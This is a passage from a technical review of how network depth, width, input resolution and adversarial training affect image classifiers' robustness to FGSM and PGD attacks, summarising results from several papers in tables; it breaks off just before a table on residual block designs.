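*Exploring the Effect of DNN Depth on Adversarial Attacks* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2025) found a less consistent effect. It tested FGSM on fully connected MNIST classifiers with one to five hidden layers. The perturbation sizes were 0.02, 0.04 and 0.1 on a 0–1 pixel scale, or about 5, 10 and 26 grey levels.

| Hidden layers | Parameters | Clean accuracy | ε ≈ 5 | ε ≈ 10 | ε ≈ 26 |
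|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,000 | 88.3% | 84.5% | 76.4% | 35.3% |
| 2 | 60,000 | 88.9% | 84.3% | 76.5% | 42.5% |
| 3 | 76,000 | 87.4% | 83.3% | 74.9% | 47.9% |
| 4 | 192,000 | 90.7% | 84.2% | 75.0% | 50.1% |
| 5 | 199,000 | 89.5% | 85.0% | 73.4% | 45.1% |

The network with five hidden layers did 3 points worse than the one with a single layer at ε = 10 grey levels, but 10 points better at 26. ElShehaby and Matrawy concluded that depth has a modest effect on image classifiers and that ε matters more.

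The attack could cause the reversal, since FGSM's single step may become unreliable at a shorter length in a deeper network. FGSM would then miss more of the adversarial examples that exist at 26 grey levels. An iterative attack could test this explanation.

Width also increased to 512 units when the fourth hidden layer was added, which more than doubled the parameter count, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of depth. Clean accuracy was only 87% to 91%, while simple fully connected networks usually pass 97% on MNIST, so incomplete training may have affected the results.

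Depth had a clearer effect on network-intrusion detectors, which classify records of network traffic. In *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) found across about 2,200 configurations that FGSM, PGD and the basic iterative method all succeeded more often as depth increased.

### ResNets on medical images

The direction of the effect can also change with the type of image. *On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness* compares four ResNets on chest X-rays, dermoscopy images of skin and optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans of the retina. The success rates below are calculated from the two accuracies.

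| Images | Measure | ResNet-8 | ResNet-20 | ResNet-32 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray, ε = 10 | Clean accuracy | 94.0% | 88.3% | 84.9% | 89.9% |
| Chest X-ray, ε = 10 | Accuracy under PGD | 82.1% | 74.1% | 73.0% | 61.1% |
| Chest X-ray, ε = 10 | Attack success rate | 13% | 16% | 14% | 32% |
| Dermoscopy, ε = 1 | Clean accuracy | 88.1% | 89.6% | 88.0% | 89.6% |
| Dermoscopy, ε = 1 | Accuracy under PGD | 82.4% | 74.5% | 80.0% | 74.9% |
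| Dermoscopy, ε = 1 | Attack success rate | 7% | 17% | 9% | 16% |
| Retinal OCT, ε = 4 | Clean accuracy | 78.1% | 71.0% | 62.8% | 88.7% |
| Retinal OCT, ε = 4 | Accuracy under PGD | 47.3% | 62.6% | 57.1% | 68.0% |
| Retinal OCT, ε = 4 | Attack success rate | 39% | 12% | 9% | 23% |

On chest X-rays, accuracy under PGD fell with every increase in depth, but the three shallowest networks also differed in clean accuracy. The attack's success rate was almost the same against all three, at 13% to 16%, and only ResNet-50 was clearly easier to fool.

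On retinal scans, accuracy under PGD mostly rose with depth and was highest for ResNet-50. Much of ResNet-50's lead came from its higher accuracy on unattacked scans. PGD made it misclassify 23% of the scans it had originally classified correctly, about twice the rate for ResNet-20 or ResNet-32. ResNet-8 was by far the easiest to fool on these scans, although it was the hardest to fool on the other two kinds of image.

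The uneven clean accuracies suggest that some networks trained better than others, which could affect robustness as much as depth does. ResNet-50 also usually has wider layers and a different kind of block from the smaller ResNets, so the last column may not isolate depth. The table shows that deeper ResNets are neither always weaker nor always stronger, but it can't establish that X-rays and retinal scans call for different depths.

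### Robustness measured in attack time

In *A Systematic Approach to Robustness Modelling for Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024), Meyers, Saleh Sedghpour and colleagues measured how long a network withstands an attack instead of how large the perturbation has to be. They ran several attacks on five ResNets of different depths, using MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

They borrowed their method from survival analysis, which engineers use to predict when a part will fail. S(t) is the probability that the attack has not caused an error by time t. A property such as depth can stretch or compress the time scale:

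S(t) = S₀(t/φ)

Here S₀ is the baseline survival curve, and φ = 2 means the network typically lasts twice as long. Meyers and colleagues then divided the training time per picture by the expected survival time. They call a network broken if this ratio is much greater than 1, because attacking it then takes less time than training it.

The study found that extra layers made training more expensive but gave little or no benefit under attack. Its revised version, *A Training Rate and Survival Heuristic for Inference and Robustness Evaluation (TRASHFIRE)* (2024), attributes the small gain in survival time mostly to slower inference. If each attack step takes three times as long on a deeper network, that network survives three times as long under the same number of steps, even if its images need no larger change to be misclassified.

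The result doesn't show that minimum distortion is the same at every depth. The cost ratio can't show this either, because it depends on training speed and attack speed, which aren't properties of the decision boundary.

### Input resolution as a rival explanation

If vulnerability grows with the number of pixel values, differences between networks with different input sizes can come from resolution rather than depth or design. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested their √d prediction in trained networks by enlarging CIFAR-10 pictures from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side. They copied neighbouring pixels, which added no information, and kept the number of parameters the same.

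Clean accuracy did not depend on image size, but the ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient still grew in proportion to √d, and PGD at a fixed ε of about 0.2 grey levels succeeded more often on larger images. The dependence on input size therefore persisted after ordinary training. The networks had very similar structures, however, so the experiment did not test whether depth still has no effect after training.

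In June 2026, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, tested larger images whose extra pixels held real detail instead of copies of existing pixels. They shrank high-resolution photographs to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels per side and trained a separate network at each size for every combination of three datasets, four architectures and four training or defence methods, making 192 networks. They then used an iterative attack to search for the smallest perturbation that would fool each network on each picture.

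They report the mean squared change per pixel value that was enough for a 90% success rate. Its square root is easier to compare with other perturbation sizes. For ordinarily trained networks on Food-30, a set of food photographs in 30 classes, it was as follows, in grey levels:

| Network | 64 pixels | 128 pixels | 256 pixels | 400 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3-Small | 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
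| ResNet-50 | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| EfficientNetV2-Small | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| CLIP with a small classifier | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.20 |

Raising the resolution of the same photographs from 64 to 400 pixels cut the distortion needed to fool ResNet-50 to about a third. For the most robust network at each resolution, the mean squared distortion fell by a factor of about 6 on Food-30 and more than 20 on a dataset of AI-generated pictures, or about 2.4 and 4.5 after taking square roots. Targeted attacks also became easier at higher resolution, and the extra distortion they needed over untargeted ones shrank.

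The √d rule predicts that distortion changes by a factor of 6.25 between 64 and 400 pixels. On Food-30, the factor for ordinarily trained networks ranged from about 2.6 to 5.3. On the AI-generated pictures, where the task was to identify which program made each one, ResNet-50's distortion fell by a factor of about 11. That task may depend on fine detail that disappears when a picture shrinks. Resolution therefore matters after training, but the size of its effect depends on the network and the task.

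Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues do not settle whether the cause is the geometry of high-dimensional data or the design of the networks. With CLIP, the distortion kept falling as the original pictures got larger, even though the program resizes every picture to 224×224 before the image encoder receives it. The number of values the attacker can change must therefore matter even when the network's input size is fixed. Clean accuracy was also typically higher at higher resolution, so these networks differed in more than robustness, a problem that the enlarged CIFAR-10 pictures avoid.

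The √d rule also gives a rough estimate of resolution's effect in the comparison by Su and colleagues. Going from AlexNet's 227-pixel inputs to NASNet's 331-pixel inputs would reduce the distortion by a factor of about 1.5. The fitted distortions differ by a factor of 3.4, so resolution could account for some of the gap but probably not all of it. Resolution cannot explain the trend among their ResNets, which all received images of the same size.

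### Which claims survive training

The claim best supported in trained image classifiers is that higher input resolution makes small perturbations more effective. It held whether or not the extra pixels added information.

At 400 pixels, fooling ResNet-50 on Food-30 took about twice the distortion needed to fool MobileNet, so the claim that vulnerability is the same whatever the architecture is not literally true. Sensitivity levelled off with depth in Kent's trained networks and barely changed across the ResNets, which contradicts the claim that it grows exponentially with depth. Zhu and colleagues' predictions about initialisation have not been tested in deep classifiers whose weights change substantially during training.

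Depth had no consistent effect across the experiments. Extra layers made some very shallow networks more robust, made Kent's plain convolutional networks more vulnerable up to 32 layers, and had mixed effects on medical images. In ordinarily trained ResNets on natural photographs, the effect is small. Kent's susceptibility ratio rose slightly with depth, while Su and colleagues found that deeper ResNets were slightly harder to fool. These findings could both be true if the logit gap grew faster than the gradient. Measuring both quantities in the same ResNets, at one resolution and with similar clean accuracy, would test that explanation.

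## Larger and deeper networks under adversarial training

Larger networks usually withstand attacks better under adversarial training, whereas depth has a small and inconsistent effect on robustness in ordinarily trained networks. In the largest depth test on ImageNet, accuracy under attack rose with every increase in depth from 152 to 638 layers. The total gain was only 4.5 percentage points, and most of it came with higher accuracy on unaltered images.

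### An attack inside every training step

Mądry and colleagues describe adversarial training as a min-max problem:

min_θ E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max_{‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε} J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights and E for the average over labelled pictures. The inner maximization is an attack that holds the weights fixed and looks for the perturbation within the budget that raises the loss most. The outer minimization adjusts the weights to lower the average loss on the attacked pictures.

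In practice, training repeats three steps for each small batch of pictures:

1. Run PGD on every picture against the current weights.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, using the attacked pictures.
3. Update the weights and discard the perturbations.

Step 2 treats each perturbation as fixed, even though the worst perturbation changes with the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this if the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds exactly, because ReLU has a kink at zero and PGD finds only local maxima. When Mądry and colleagues used the method, the loss on attacked images still fell steadily during training.

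Adversarial training with n attack steps takes roughly n + 1 times as much computation per update as ordinary training. Partly for this reason, few researchers have used it to train the same network at many depths.

### Why a robust boundary may need a larger network

Mądry and colleagues illustrate the need for larger networks with points in a plane. With an ℓ∞ budget of ε, an attacker can move a point anywhere within a square of side 2ε centred on it. In their drawing, a straight line separates two classes of points but cuts through some of the squares, and a boundary that avoids every square has to bend.

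For example, suppose one class has points at (0, 0) and (10, 0), and the other has a single point at (5, 1). The horizontal line at height 0.5 separates them. With ε = 2, the squares around the first two points cover heights from −2 to 2, and the square around the third covers heights from −1 to 3. No straight line can now separate the classes, but a curved boundary can pass through the gaps between the squares, which are 1 unit wide. Once ε exceeds 2.5, squares from different classes overlap, and no classifier of any size can classify every point in them correctly.

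A network without hidden layers can produce only straight boundaries. Wider or additional hidden layers allow more bends, so this argument supports making networks larger, whether by width or depth.

### More blocks and more filters in Inception v3

In 2016 Kurakin and colleagues used ImageNet to test how network size affects robustness, with and without adversarial training. For adversarial training, they replaced half of the pictures in each batch of 32 with attacked versions, made with one step towards the least likely class. They varied ε at random up to 16, because networks trained at a single ε became robust only at that ε.

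Kurakin and colleagues avoided FGSM because it uses the true label. A network trained on FGSM images classified 87.0% of such images correctly at ε = 16, but only 76.6% of unaltered images. They believe the network had learned to recognise the perturbation's simple pattern, which revealed the label. They call this label leaking.

In their depth experiment, they added two Inception blocks to the network. The table gives accuracy under the one-step least-likely-class attack.

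| Network | Training | Unaltered | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | Ordinary | 78.4% | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| With two more blocks | Ordinary | 78.7% | 33.5% | 30.0% | 30.0% | 31.6% |
| Inception v3 | Adversarial | 77.6% | 73.5% | 74.0% | 74.5% | 73.9% |
| With two more blocks | Adversarial | 78.1% | 75.4% | 75.7% | 75.6% | 74.4% |

The accuracies under attack don't support Kurakin and colleagues' conclusion that the deeper network benefits more from adversarial training. At ε = 16, adversarial training added 44.4 points to the original network and 42.8 to the deeper one, and the original also gained more at the other three sizes. The gap in accuracy between unaltered and attacked pictures was smaller for the deeper network at ε = 2 (2.7 points, compared with 4.1 for the original), but it was 3.7 points for both networks at ε = 16.

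The added blocks changed more than depth, so Kurakin and colleagues then ran a more controlled test of width. They multiplied the number of filters in every convolution by a factor between 0.5 and 2. Doubling the filters doubles both the inputs and the outputs of each layer, which roughly quadruples the weights, so the widest network had about 16 times as many weights as the narrowest. To allow for differences in ordinary accuracy, they divided accuracy under attack by accuracy on unaltered pictures.

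For ordinarily trained networks, this ratio was highest at an intermediate width. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that the largest networks may have overfitted. For adversarially trained networks, the ratio rose steadily with width under the one-step attack and came close to 1 at twice the usual width. It mostly rose under iterative attacks too, but never came near 1.

One-step adversarial training gave almost no protection against iterative attacks. At ε = 16, the adversarially trained Inception v3 classified 73.9% of images correctly under the one-step attack but only 1.5% under the iterative least-likely-class attack, compared with 0.7% for the ordinarily trained network. The ratio of attacked to unaltered accuracy was therefore about 0.95 under the one-step attack and 0.02 under the iterative one, so a rise towards 1 under the one-step attack is little evidence of resistance to a stronger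 attacker.

Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on iterative attacks, without success, and suggested that much larger networks might be needed. Later work on CIFAR-10 suggests that success depends on the number of attack steps instead. In *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019) trained the same wide ResNet at ε = 8 with different numbers of PGD steps, then tested each version with a much stronger attack that targets every wrong class in turn.

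| PGD steps in training | Unaltered | Under the strong attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.4% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 83.7% | 0.0% |
| 4 | 87.7% | 45.9% |
| 8 | 87.2% | 46.0% |
| 16 | 86.8% | 46.1% |

To find out what went wrong with one or two steps, Qin and colleagues measured how far the loss departs from a straight-line prediction within the budget:

γ = max_{‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε} | J(x + δ) − J(x) − δ · ∇J(x) |

This error was around 10 after training with one or two steps and around 0.1 with four or more. For comparison, guessing evenly among ten classes gives a loss of 2.3. Training with too few steps had produced gradient masking, in which the loss curved so sharply that the gradient pointed short attacks in the wrong direction.

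### PGD training on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Mądry and colleagues trained networks of different sizes against PGD. On MNIST, they started with a tiny convolutional network with two filters in its first layer, four in its second and 64 hidden units, then repeatedly doubled its size. The perturbation budget was 0.3 on the 0–1 scale, or about 77 grey levels.

After PGD training, the smallest networks assigned every picture to the same class, although the same networks could become accurate classifiers with ordinary training. A network too small to be both accurate and robust can reach a lower loss under the min-max objective by ignoring the picture. If it gives all ten classes a probability of about 10%, its loss is 2.3 on every picture, and no attack can raise it. A more accurate network has a loss of 4.6 if an attack can push the true class's probability down to 1%.

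As the networks grew, their loss on attacked pictures fell. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues compared a small ResNet with a version whose layers were ten times as wide. These are the accuracies at ε = 8:

| Network | Training | Unaltered | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Ordinary | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% |
| Ten times wider | Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| Small | FGSM | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% |
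| Ten times wider | FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| Small | PGD | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% |
| Ten times wider | PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

Both networks had the same number of layers, so this experiment shows the effect of width, not depth. Most of the wider network's layers had about 100 times as many weights, yet after PGD training its robust accuracy was only 2.1 points higher than the small network's. Its accuracy on unaltered images was 7.9 points higher. The PGD attack turned about 48% of its correct answers into errors, compared with 45% for the small network, so the wider network's higher robust accuracy came from starting with more correct answers.

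The choice of attack can reverse such a comparison. In *What Do Adversarially trained Neural Networks Focus*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2022) trained ResNet-20 and the wider, deeper WideResNet-34-10 with seven-step PGD. The larger network was slightly more accurate under 20-step PGD (44.5% against 43.1%) but much less accurate under an attack that uses the Carlini–Wagner loss (26.6% against 39.8%). Mądry and colleagues' wide network reached 46.8% under a similar attack, so the weakness probably comes from the training and not from size itself.

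### Feature denoising and long attacks on ImageNet

Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, made PGD training work on ImageNet at ε = 16. They trained only on adversarial images, each generated with 30 PGD steps of 1 grey level towards a random class. Training on 128 GPUs took about 38 hours for ResNet-101 and 52 hours for ResNet-152.

The tests also used PGD aimed at a random class. An image counted as correct only if the network still predicted its true class. After ten attack steps, accuracy was 49.7% for ResNet-101 and 52.5% for ResNet-152. The 51 extra layers added 2.8 points, or about 0.055 points per layer.

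Ten steps were far too few to measure robustness. With 2,000 steps, ResNet-152's accuracy fell to 39.2%. Accuracy dropped only slightly between 1,000 and 2,000 steps, which suggests that more steps of the same attack would not have lowered it much further.

The paper's main proposal is a change of architecture. Xie and colleagues noticed that a perturbation grows as it passes through the layers, and that it produces strong responses in parts of the picture with no relevant content. They added four blocks to ResNet-152 to smooth out this noise. The best version replaces the features xᵢ at each position with a weighted average over all positions:

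yᵢ = (1/C) Σⱼ f(xᵢ, xⱼ) xⱼ

The function f gives more weight to positions with similar features, and C normalizes the weights. This is essentially the self-attention that vision transformers use. A 1×1 convolution then processes the result, and a skip connection adds it to the original features. Removing the convolution lowered accuracy under a 100-step attack from 45.5% to 36.8%, and the network failed to train without the skip connection.

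The four denoising blocks raised accuracy from 52.5% to 55.7% under a 10-step attack and from 39.2% to 42.6% under a 2,000-step attack. To check whether the extra layers alone could explain the gain, Xie and colleagues instead added four standard ResNet blocks, making a 164-layer network. These helped, but less than any of the denoising blocks. Blocks that kept the convolution but didn't smooth the features also did worse than smoothing blocks with the same number of parameters.

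The result was similar for perturbations made on other networks. When an image had to be classified correctly under each of five such attacks (ε = 32) to count, the plain ResNet-152 had 43.1% accuracy. Adding blocks without smoothing raised this to 44.1%, and adding the best denoising blocks raised it to 46.4%.

After ordinary training, none of these additions changed accuracy on unaltered pictures by more than 0.2 points, so this accuracy is a poor guide to which design will work best under adversarial training.

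### ResNets with up to 638 layers

Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, applied the same training method to much deeper networks. They added residual blocks to ResNet-152 and kept ε at 16. The last two columns show the accuracy gained per 100 added layers, relative to the next shallower network.

| Layers | Unaltered | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 2,000 steps | Gain per 100 layers, 10 steps | Gain per 100 layers, 2,000 steps |
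|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 152 | 62.1% | 52.4% | 42.2% | | |
| 200 | 63.5% | 53.8% | 43.8% | 2.9 points | 3.3 points |
| 338 | 65.4% | 55.5% | 44.6% | 1.2 points | 0.6 points |
| 518 | 66.7% | 56.7% | 46.2% | 0.7 points | 0.9 points |
| 638 | 67.2% | 57.2% | 46.7% | 0.4 points | 0.4 points |

With adversarial training, increasing depth from 152 to 638 layers raised accuracy against 2,000-step attacks by 4.5 points, or about 0.009 points per added layer. Accuracy kept rising with depth, but by less per layer. With ordinary training, accuracy on unaltered images levelled off beyond about 200 layers. Going from 152 to 338 layers raised it by only 0.5 points, compared with a 2.4-point gain in accuracy under attack with adversarial training.

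Gradient masking is an unlikely explanation for this gain. If the deeper networks merely slowed the attack down, their advantage should shrink considerably as the attack takes more steps, but it fell only from 4.8 points at ten steps to 4.5 at 2,000.

Xie and Yuille argue that attacked pictures are harder to learn than unaltered ones, so that even a 152-layer network underfits them. Accuracy on unaltered pictures also rose with depth, which fits this explanation. If pictures that were misclassified before the 2,000-step attack remained misclassified, the attack made ResNet-152 lose 32.0% of its correct answers and ResNet-638 lose 30.5%. If ResNet-638 had also lost 32.0%, its accuracy under attack would still have been 45.7%. About 3.5 points of its 4.5-point lead over ResNet-152 under attack therefore came from classifying more unaltered pictures correctly.

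Even the remaining point is uncertain, because the paper gives ResNet-638's accuracy on unaltered pictures as 68.7% in its text but 67.2% in its table. If the higher figure is correct, the attack overturned 32.0% of the network's correct answers, the same rate as for ResNet-152.

The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of depth from the effect of size, since each extra block adds parameters. A wider ResNet-152 with as many parameters as ResNet-638 would be a useful comparison, but Xie and Yuille did not train one.

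Training details affected accuracy as much as depth did. Changing only the batch size moved ResNet-152's accuracy against 2,000-step attacks between 41.9% and 43.3%, almost as large a difference as that between 152 and 200 layers. Batch normalisation had a larger effect. It normally uses averages from the current batch during training and stored averages during testing. Using the stored averages for the last ten passes through the training data raised accuracy from 39.2% to 42.2%, a bigger gain than going from 152 to 338 layers.

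Mixing unaltered pictures into the training had a still larger effect:

| ResNet-152 trained on | Unaltered | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked pictures only | 62.3% | 52.5% | 39.2% |
| Attacked and unaltered pictures | 78.0% | 56.2% | 20.9% |
| Both, with separate batch normalisation | 64.4% | 51.8% | 38.3% |
| Both, with group normalisation | 67.5% | 52.1% | 39.0% |

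Mixed training would have ranked first in a ten-step test, although it was by far the weakest under 2,000 steps. Xie and Yuille traced the problem to batch normalisation, which computes one set of averages for clean and adversarial images even though they are very different. Computing separate averages for each kind solved the problem, as did group normalisation, which processes each image on its own. The problem did not appear at ε = 8. Normalisation layers can therefore affect a comparison of architectures at large ε as much as depth does.

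### Untargeted attacks and stronger training

ImageNet accuracy at ε = 16 is much lower under an untargeted attack. Qin and colleagues retested two published ResNet-152 networks, one with denoising blocks and one without, on 1,000 images. Accuracy fell to 7.5% with the blocks and 6.3% without them. An untargeted attack is easier because any wrong class counts as a success, including one similar to the correct class.

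Qin and colleagues suspect that ε = 16 is too large. When they inspected the attacked pictures, they saw what looked like parts of objects from other classes laid over the original. At the more common ε = 4, their own adversarially trained ResNet-152 reached 39.7% accuracy under the untargeted attack, and a version with denoising blocks reached 38.9%. With only 1,000 pictures, differences of about 1 point could be due to chance, so these tests neither confirm nor rule out a small benefit from denoising. Xie and Yuille used only targeted attacks in their depth experiment, so it doesn't show how much 638 layers would help against an untargeted one.

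These experiments showed that adversarially trained ResNets keep benefiting from depth after ordinary accuracy has levelled off. Stronger training has since produced much higher robust accuracy. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks CIFAR-10 networks by accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 8. As of April 2026, it listed the network from Mądry and colleagues at 44.0% and the leader, a 94-layer wide ResNet trained with 300 million additional synthetic images, at 73.7%. On ImageNet, *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) reports that a large vision transformer beat the previous ℓ∞ record by 11.4 points.

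Much of the progress on CIFAR-10 came from training methods and data. RobustBench lists the 2017 network from Mądry and colleagues as a WideResNet-34-10, which has 34 layers and ten times the standard width. Later methods brought the same architecture to 62.8% robust accuracy with extra training data. Even an 18-layer ResNet reached 58.5% with 100 million synthetic images, well above the much larger 2017 network.

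*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), which introduced the leading network, estimates that matching human accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images with current methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, even with unlimited data. Human accuracy on these images is only about 90%, because some no longer fit their original label after the attack.

A few pairs of networks on RobustBench share a training method and differ only in depth or width. In one pair of equal width, going from 70 to 106 layers raised robust accuracy from 64.2% to 64.6%, while ordinary accuracy stayed at 88.5%. In three pairs with 34 layers, doubling the width added 0.7 to 0.8 points but roughly quadrupled the number of parameters. These differences are too small, on a test set of 10,000 images, to show whether depth or width is the better use of extra parameters.

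## Where depth and width help in residual networks

Adversarially trained residual networks become more robust when their last stage is smaller and their earlier stages are larger, and when they are deeper and narrower for the same amount of computation. Together with better block designs, these changes raise accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 by up to about 3.5 points, but by about 1 point or less in the largest networks with the strongest training. On ImageNet, a similar redesign added 6 to 9 points.

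### Stages and their cost

A wide residual network (WRN) is a ResNet with more channels in each layer. The CIFAR-10 version has three stages, or groups of residual blocks, which work at resolutions of 32×32, 16×16 and 8×8. Each block has two convolutional layers and a skip connection. A stage's depth is its number of blocks, and its width is a factor that multiplies the standard 16, 32 or 64 channels. WRN-34-10 has five blocks per stage and a width factor of 10, so its stages have 160, 320 and 640 channels. The 15 blocks contain 30 layers, and four fixed layers bring the total to 34.

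A 3×3 convolution with c input and c output channels has 9c² weights. A typical block therefore has about 0.46 million weights in the first stage, 1.8 million in the second and 7.4 million in the third. The last stage has about three-quarters of the network's 46 million parameters. But the network applies each first-stage weight at 1,024 positions and each third-stage weight at 64, so a block requires about the same amount of computation in every stage. Two networks with equal parameter counts can therefore require very different amounts of computation.

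### A smaller last stage

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, tried every combination of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 blocks across the three stages of WRN-34-10, for a total of 125 networks. They trained each with PGD on CIFAR-10 and tested it with 20-step PGD at ε = 8. They then varied the width of one stage at a time. The relative resource requirements below are calculated from the layer sizes.

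| Blocks per stage | Width factors | Parameters (millions) | Relative cost | Unaltered | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-5-5 (standard) | 10-10-10 | 46.2 | 1.00 | 87.1% | 51.4% and 52.0% (two runs) |
| 9-7-1 | 10-10-10 | 22.2 | 1.14 | 86.8% | 54.0% |
| 9-9-1 | 10-10-10 | 25.9 | 1.28 | 86.9% | 53.7% |
| 5-5-5 | 10-10-4 | 17.1 | 0.72 | 87.0% | 54.3% |
| 5-5-5 | 10-10-2 | 12.7 | 0.68 | 86.8% | 54.0% |

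The standard arrangement ranked only 45th of the 125. The best one, 9-7-1, has half the parameters but uses 14% more computation. Narrowing the last stage gave the same improvement with fewer parameters and less computation, so extra computation can't explain the improvement.

Removing blocks from either of the first two stages made the network less robust. Removing the entire last stage lowered robustness by 2 points, and making that stage both shallower and narrower was no better than only narrowing it.

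Picking the best of 125 networks by test results tends to overstate the winner's advantage, and two runs of the standard network differ by 0.6 points. The general pattern is more reliable than the exact ranking because all of the top five have only one or three blocks in the last stage.

The advantage is smaller under AutoAttack. Huang, Wang and colleagues doubled the 10-10-4 widths to make WRN-34-R (68 million parameters) and compared it with WRN-34-12 (66 million). With standard PGD training, WRN-34-R led by 2.3 points under PGD and 0.9 under AutoAttack. They also tested TRADES, a form of adversarial training that rewards accuracy and stable predictions separately. WRN-34-R's lead under AutoAttack was 1.6 points with TRADES and 0.6 points with a method that used 500,000 extra images.

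WRN-34-R needs twice as much computation as WRN-34-12. In *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2023) trained both with TRADES, along with WRN-46-14, which needs about as much computation as WRN-34-R. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 53.2% for WRN-34-R, 52.0% for WRN-34-12 and 52.6% for WRN-46-14. WRN-34-R therefore leads by 0.6 points when computation is about equal, and it has about half as many parameters as WRN-46-14.

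### Does a lower Lipschitz constant explain the gain?

Huang, Wang and colleagues explain their result with a version of the Lipschitz product bound. For layers of width hⱼ whose weights are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σⱼ, they show that the expected Lipschitz constant is at most

∏ⱼ (√hⱼ₋₁ + √hⱼ) · σⱼ

They conclude that wider and deeper networks are more sensitive, but the bound grows with width only if the weights don't shrink to compensate. With He initialisation, σ is √(2/h), so each layer with equal input and output widths contributes a factor of about 2.8, whatever that width is.

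Their measurements are more informative. They measured the network's sensitivity by dividing the change in each test image's logits under PGD by the size of the perturbation. As the last stage shrank, sensitivity fell and the attack changed the predicted class of fewer images. But narrowing the second stage also lowered sensitivity without making the network more robust. A robust network therefore needs enough capacity in its earlier stages to keep the classes apart, as well as lower sensitivity.

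### Wider networks need stronger regularisation

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, studied the same WRN-34 design with all three stages equally wide. They wrote the training loss for a picture as

J(x, y) + λ · max_{‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε} [J(x + δ, y) − J(x, y)]

The first term rewards accuracy on the unaltered image. The second penalises the damage an attack can do, and λ sets the strength of this penalty (regularisation). With λ = 1, the formula becomes the objective of Mądry and colleagues. TRADES replaces the bracketed term with a measure of how far the attack moves the predicted probabilities.

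Wu and colleagues also measured perturbation stability, the share of pictures whose predicted class doesn't change under attack, whether or not it was correct. A picture counts towards robust accuracy only if its prediction is both correct and stable. These are their TRADES results on CIFAR-10 under PGD, first with the usual λ of 6 and then with the best λ for each width:

| Width factor | λ | Unaltered | Stability | Robust accuracy |
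|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 76.3% | 69.3% | 47.8% |
| 5 | 6 | 84.4% | 68.3% | 54.5% |
| 10 | 6 | 84.9% | 67.3% | 54.2% |
| 1 | 9 | 73.8% | 71.9% | 48.0% |
| 5 | 12 | 81.6% | 72.0% | 55.6% |
| 10 | 18 | 82.2% | 72.0% | 56.4% |

At λ = 6, stability falls as width grows, and the widest network is slightly less robust than the middle one. When each network uses its best λ, the widest is just as stable as the middle one and more accurate. A wider network therefore gains accuracy but loses stability at a fixed λ, and a larger λ restores the stability.

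Even the small reversal at λ = 6 depends on the attack. Under the Carlini–Wagner loss, FAB and Square Attack, the widest network was already 0.6 to 0.9 points ahead of the middle one.

These results support the belief that capacity helps and suggest that earlier experiments underestimated how much. Wu and colleagues likewise gained only 2.1 points from making the network ten times as wide when they used the objective of Mądry and colleagues. When they chose the best λ for each width, the gain rose to 6.5 points. A higher λ might increase it further, because the best λ for the widest network was the highest they tried.

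The gains from added width diminish, however. In the table, increasing width from 1 to 5 adds 7.6 points at the best λ, while increasing it from 5 to 10 adds 0.8 and roughly quadruples the number of parameters.

Wu and colleagues devised a method that adjusts λ during training, which avoids a separate search for every width. It keeps the ratio between the two loss terms close to the value that worked best in a thin network. For WRN-34-10 this took 50 GPU-hours, compared with 192 for a manual search. The network reached 54.7% under AutoAttack, against 53.1% for the original TRADES version, although a change in the learning-rate schedule may account for part of the difference. The 1.6-point gain equals WRN-34-R's lead over WRN-34-12 with TRADES, so a comparison of architectures at one fixed λ may partly reflect how well that value suits each network.

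Wu and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for the lower stability. Their upper bound on the gradient grows as √(mH) for H layers of width m, but it applies only to very wide networks whose weights barely change during training.

### Better blocks and the 7:3 rule

Huang, Lu and colleagues trained more than 1,200 networks to study blocks, depth and width. They started with the basic block of two 3×3 convolutions and compared it with a bottleneck block, in which a 1×1 convolution reduces the number of channels before a single 3×3 convolution and another restores it. They then changed the bottleneck block in three steps:

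- splitting the 3×3 convolution into parallel groups of channels
- feeding the output of each group into the next, which they call hierarchical convolution
- adding squeeze-and-excitation (SE), a form of attention that computes one weight for each channel from the channels' averages over the whole picture, with a skip connection around it.

Each row below includes the changes in the rows above it. The five networks each have 262 to 270 million parameters and use about 39 billion operations per image.

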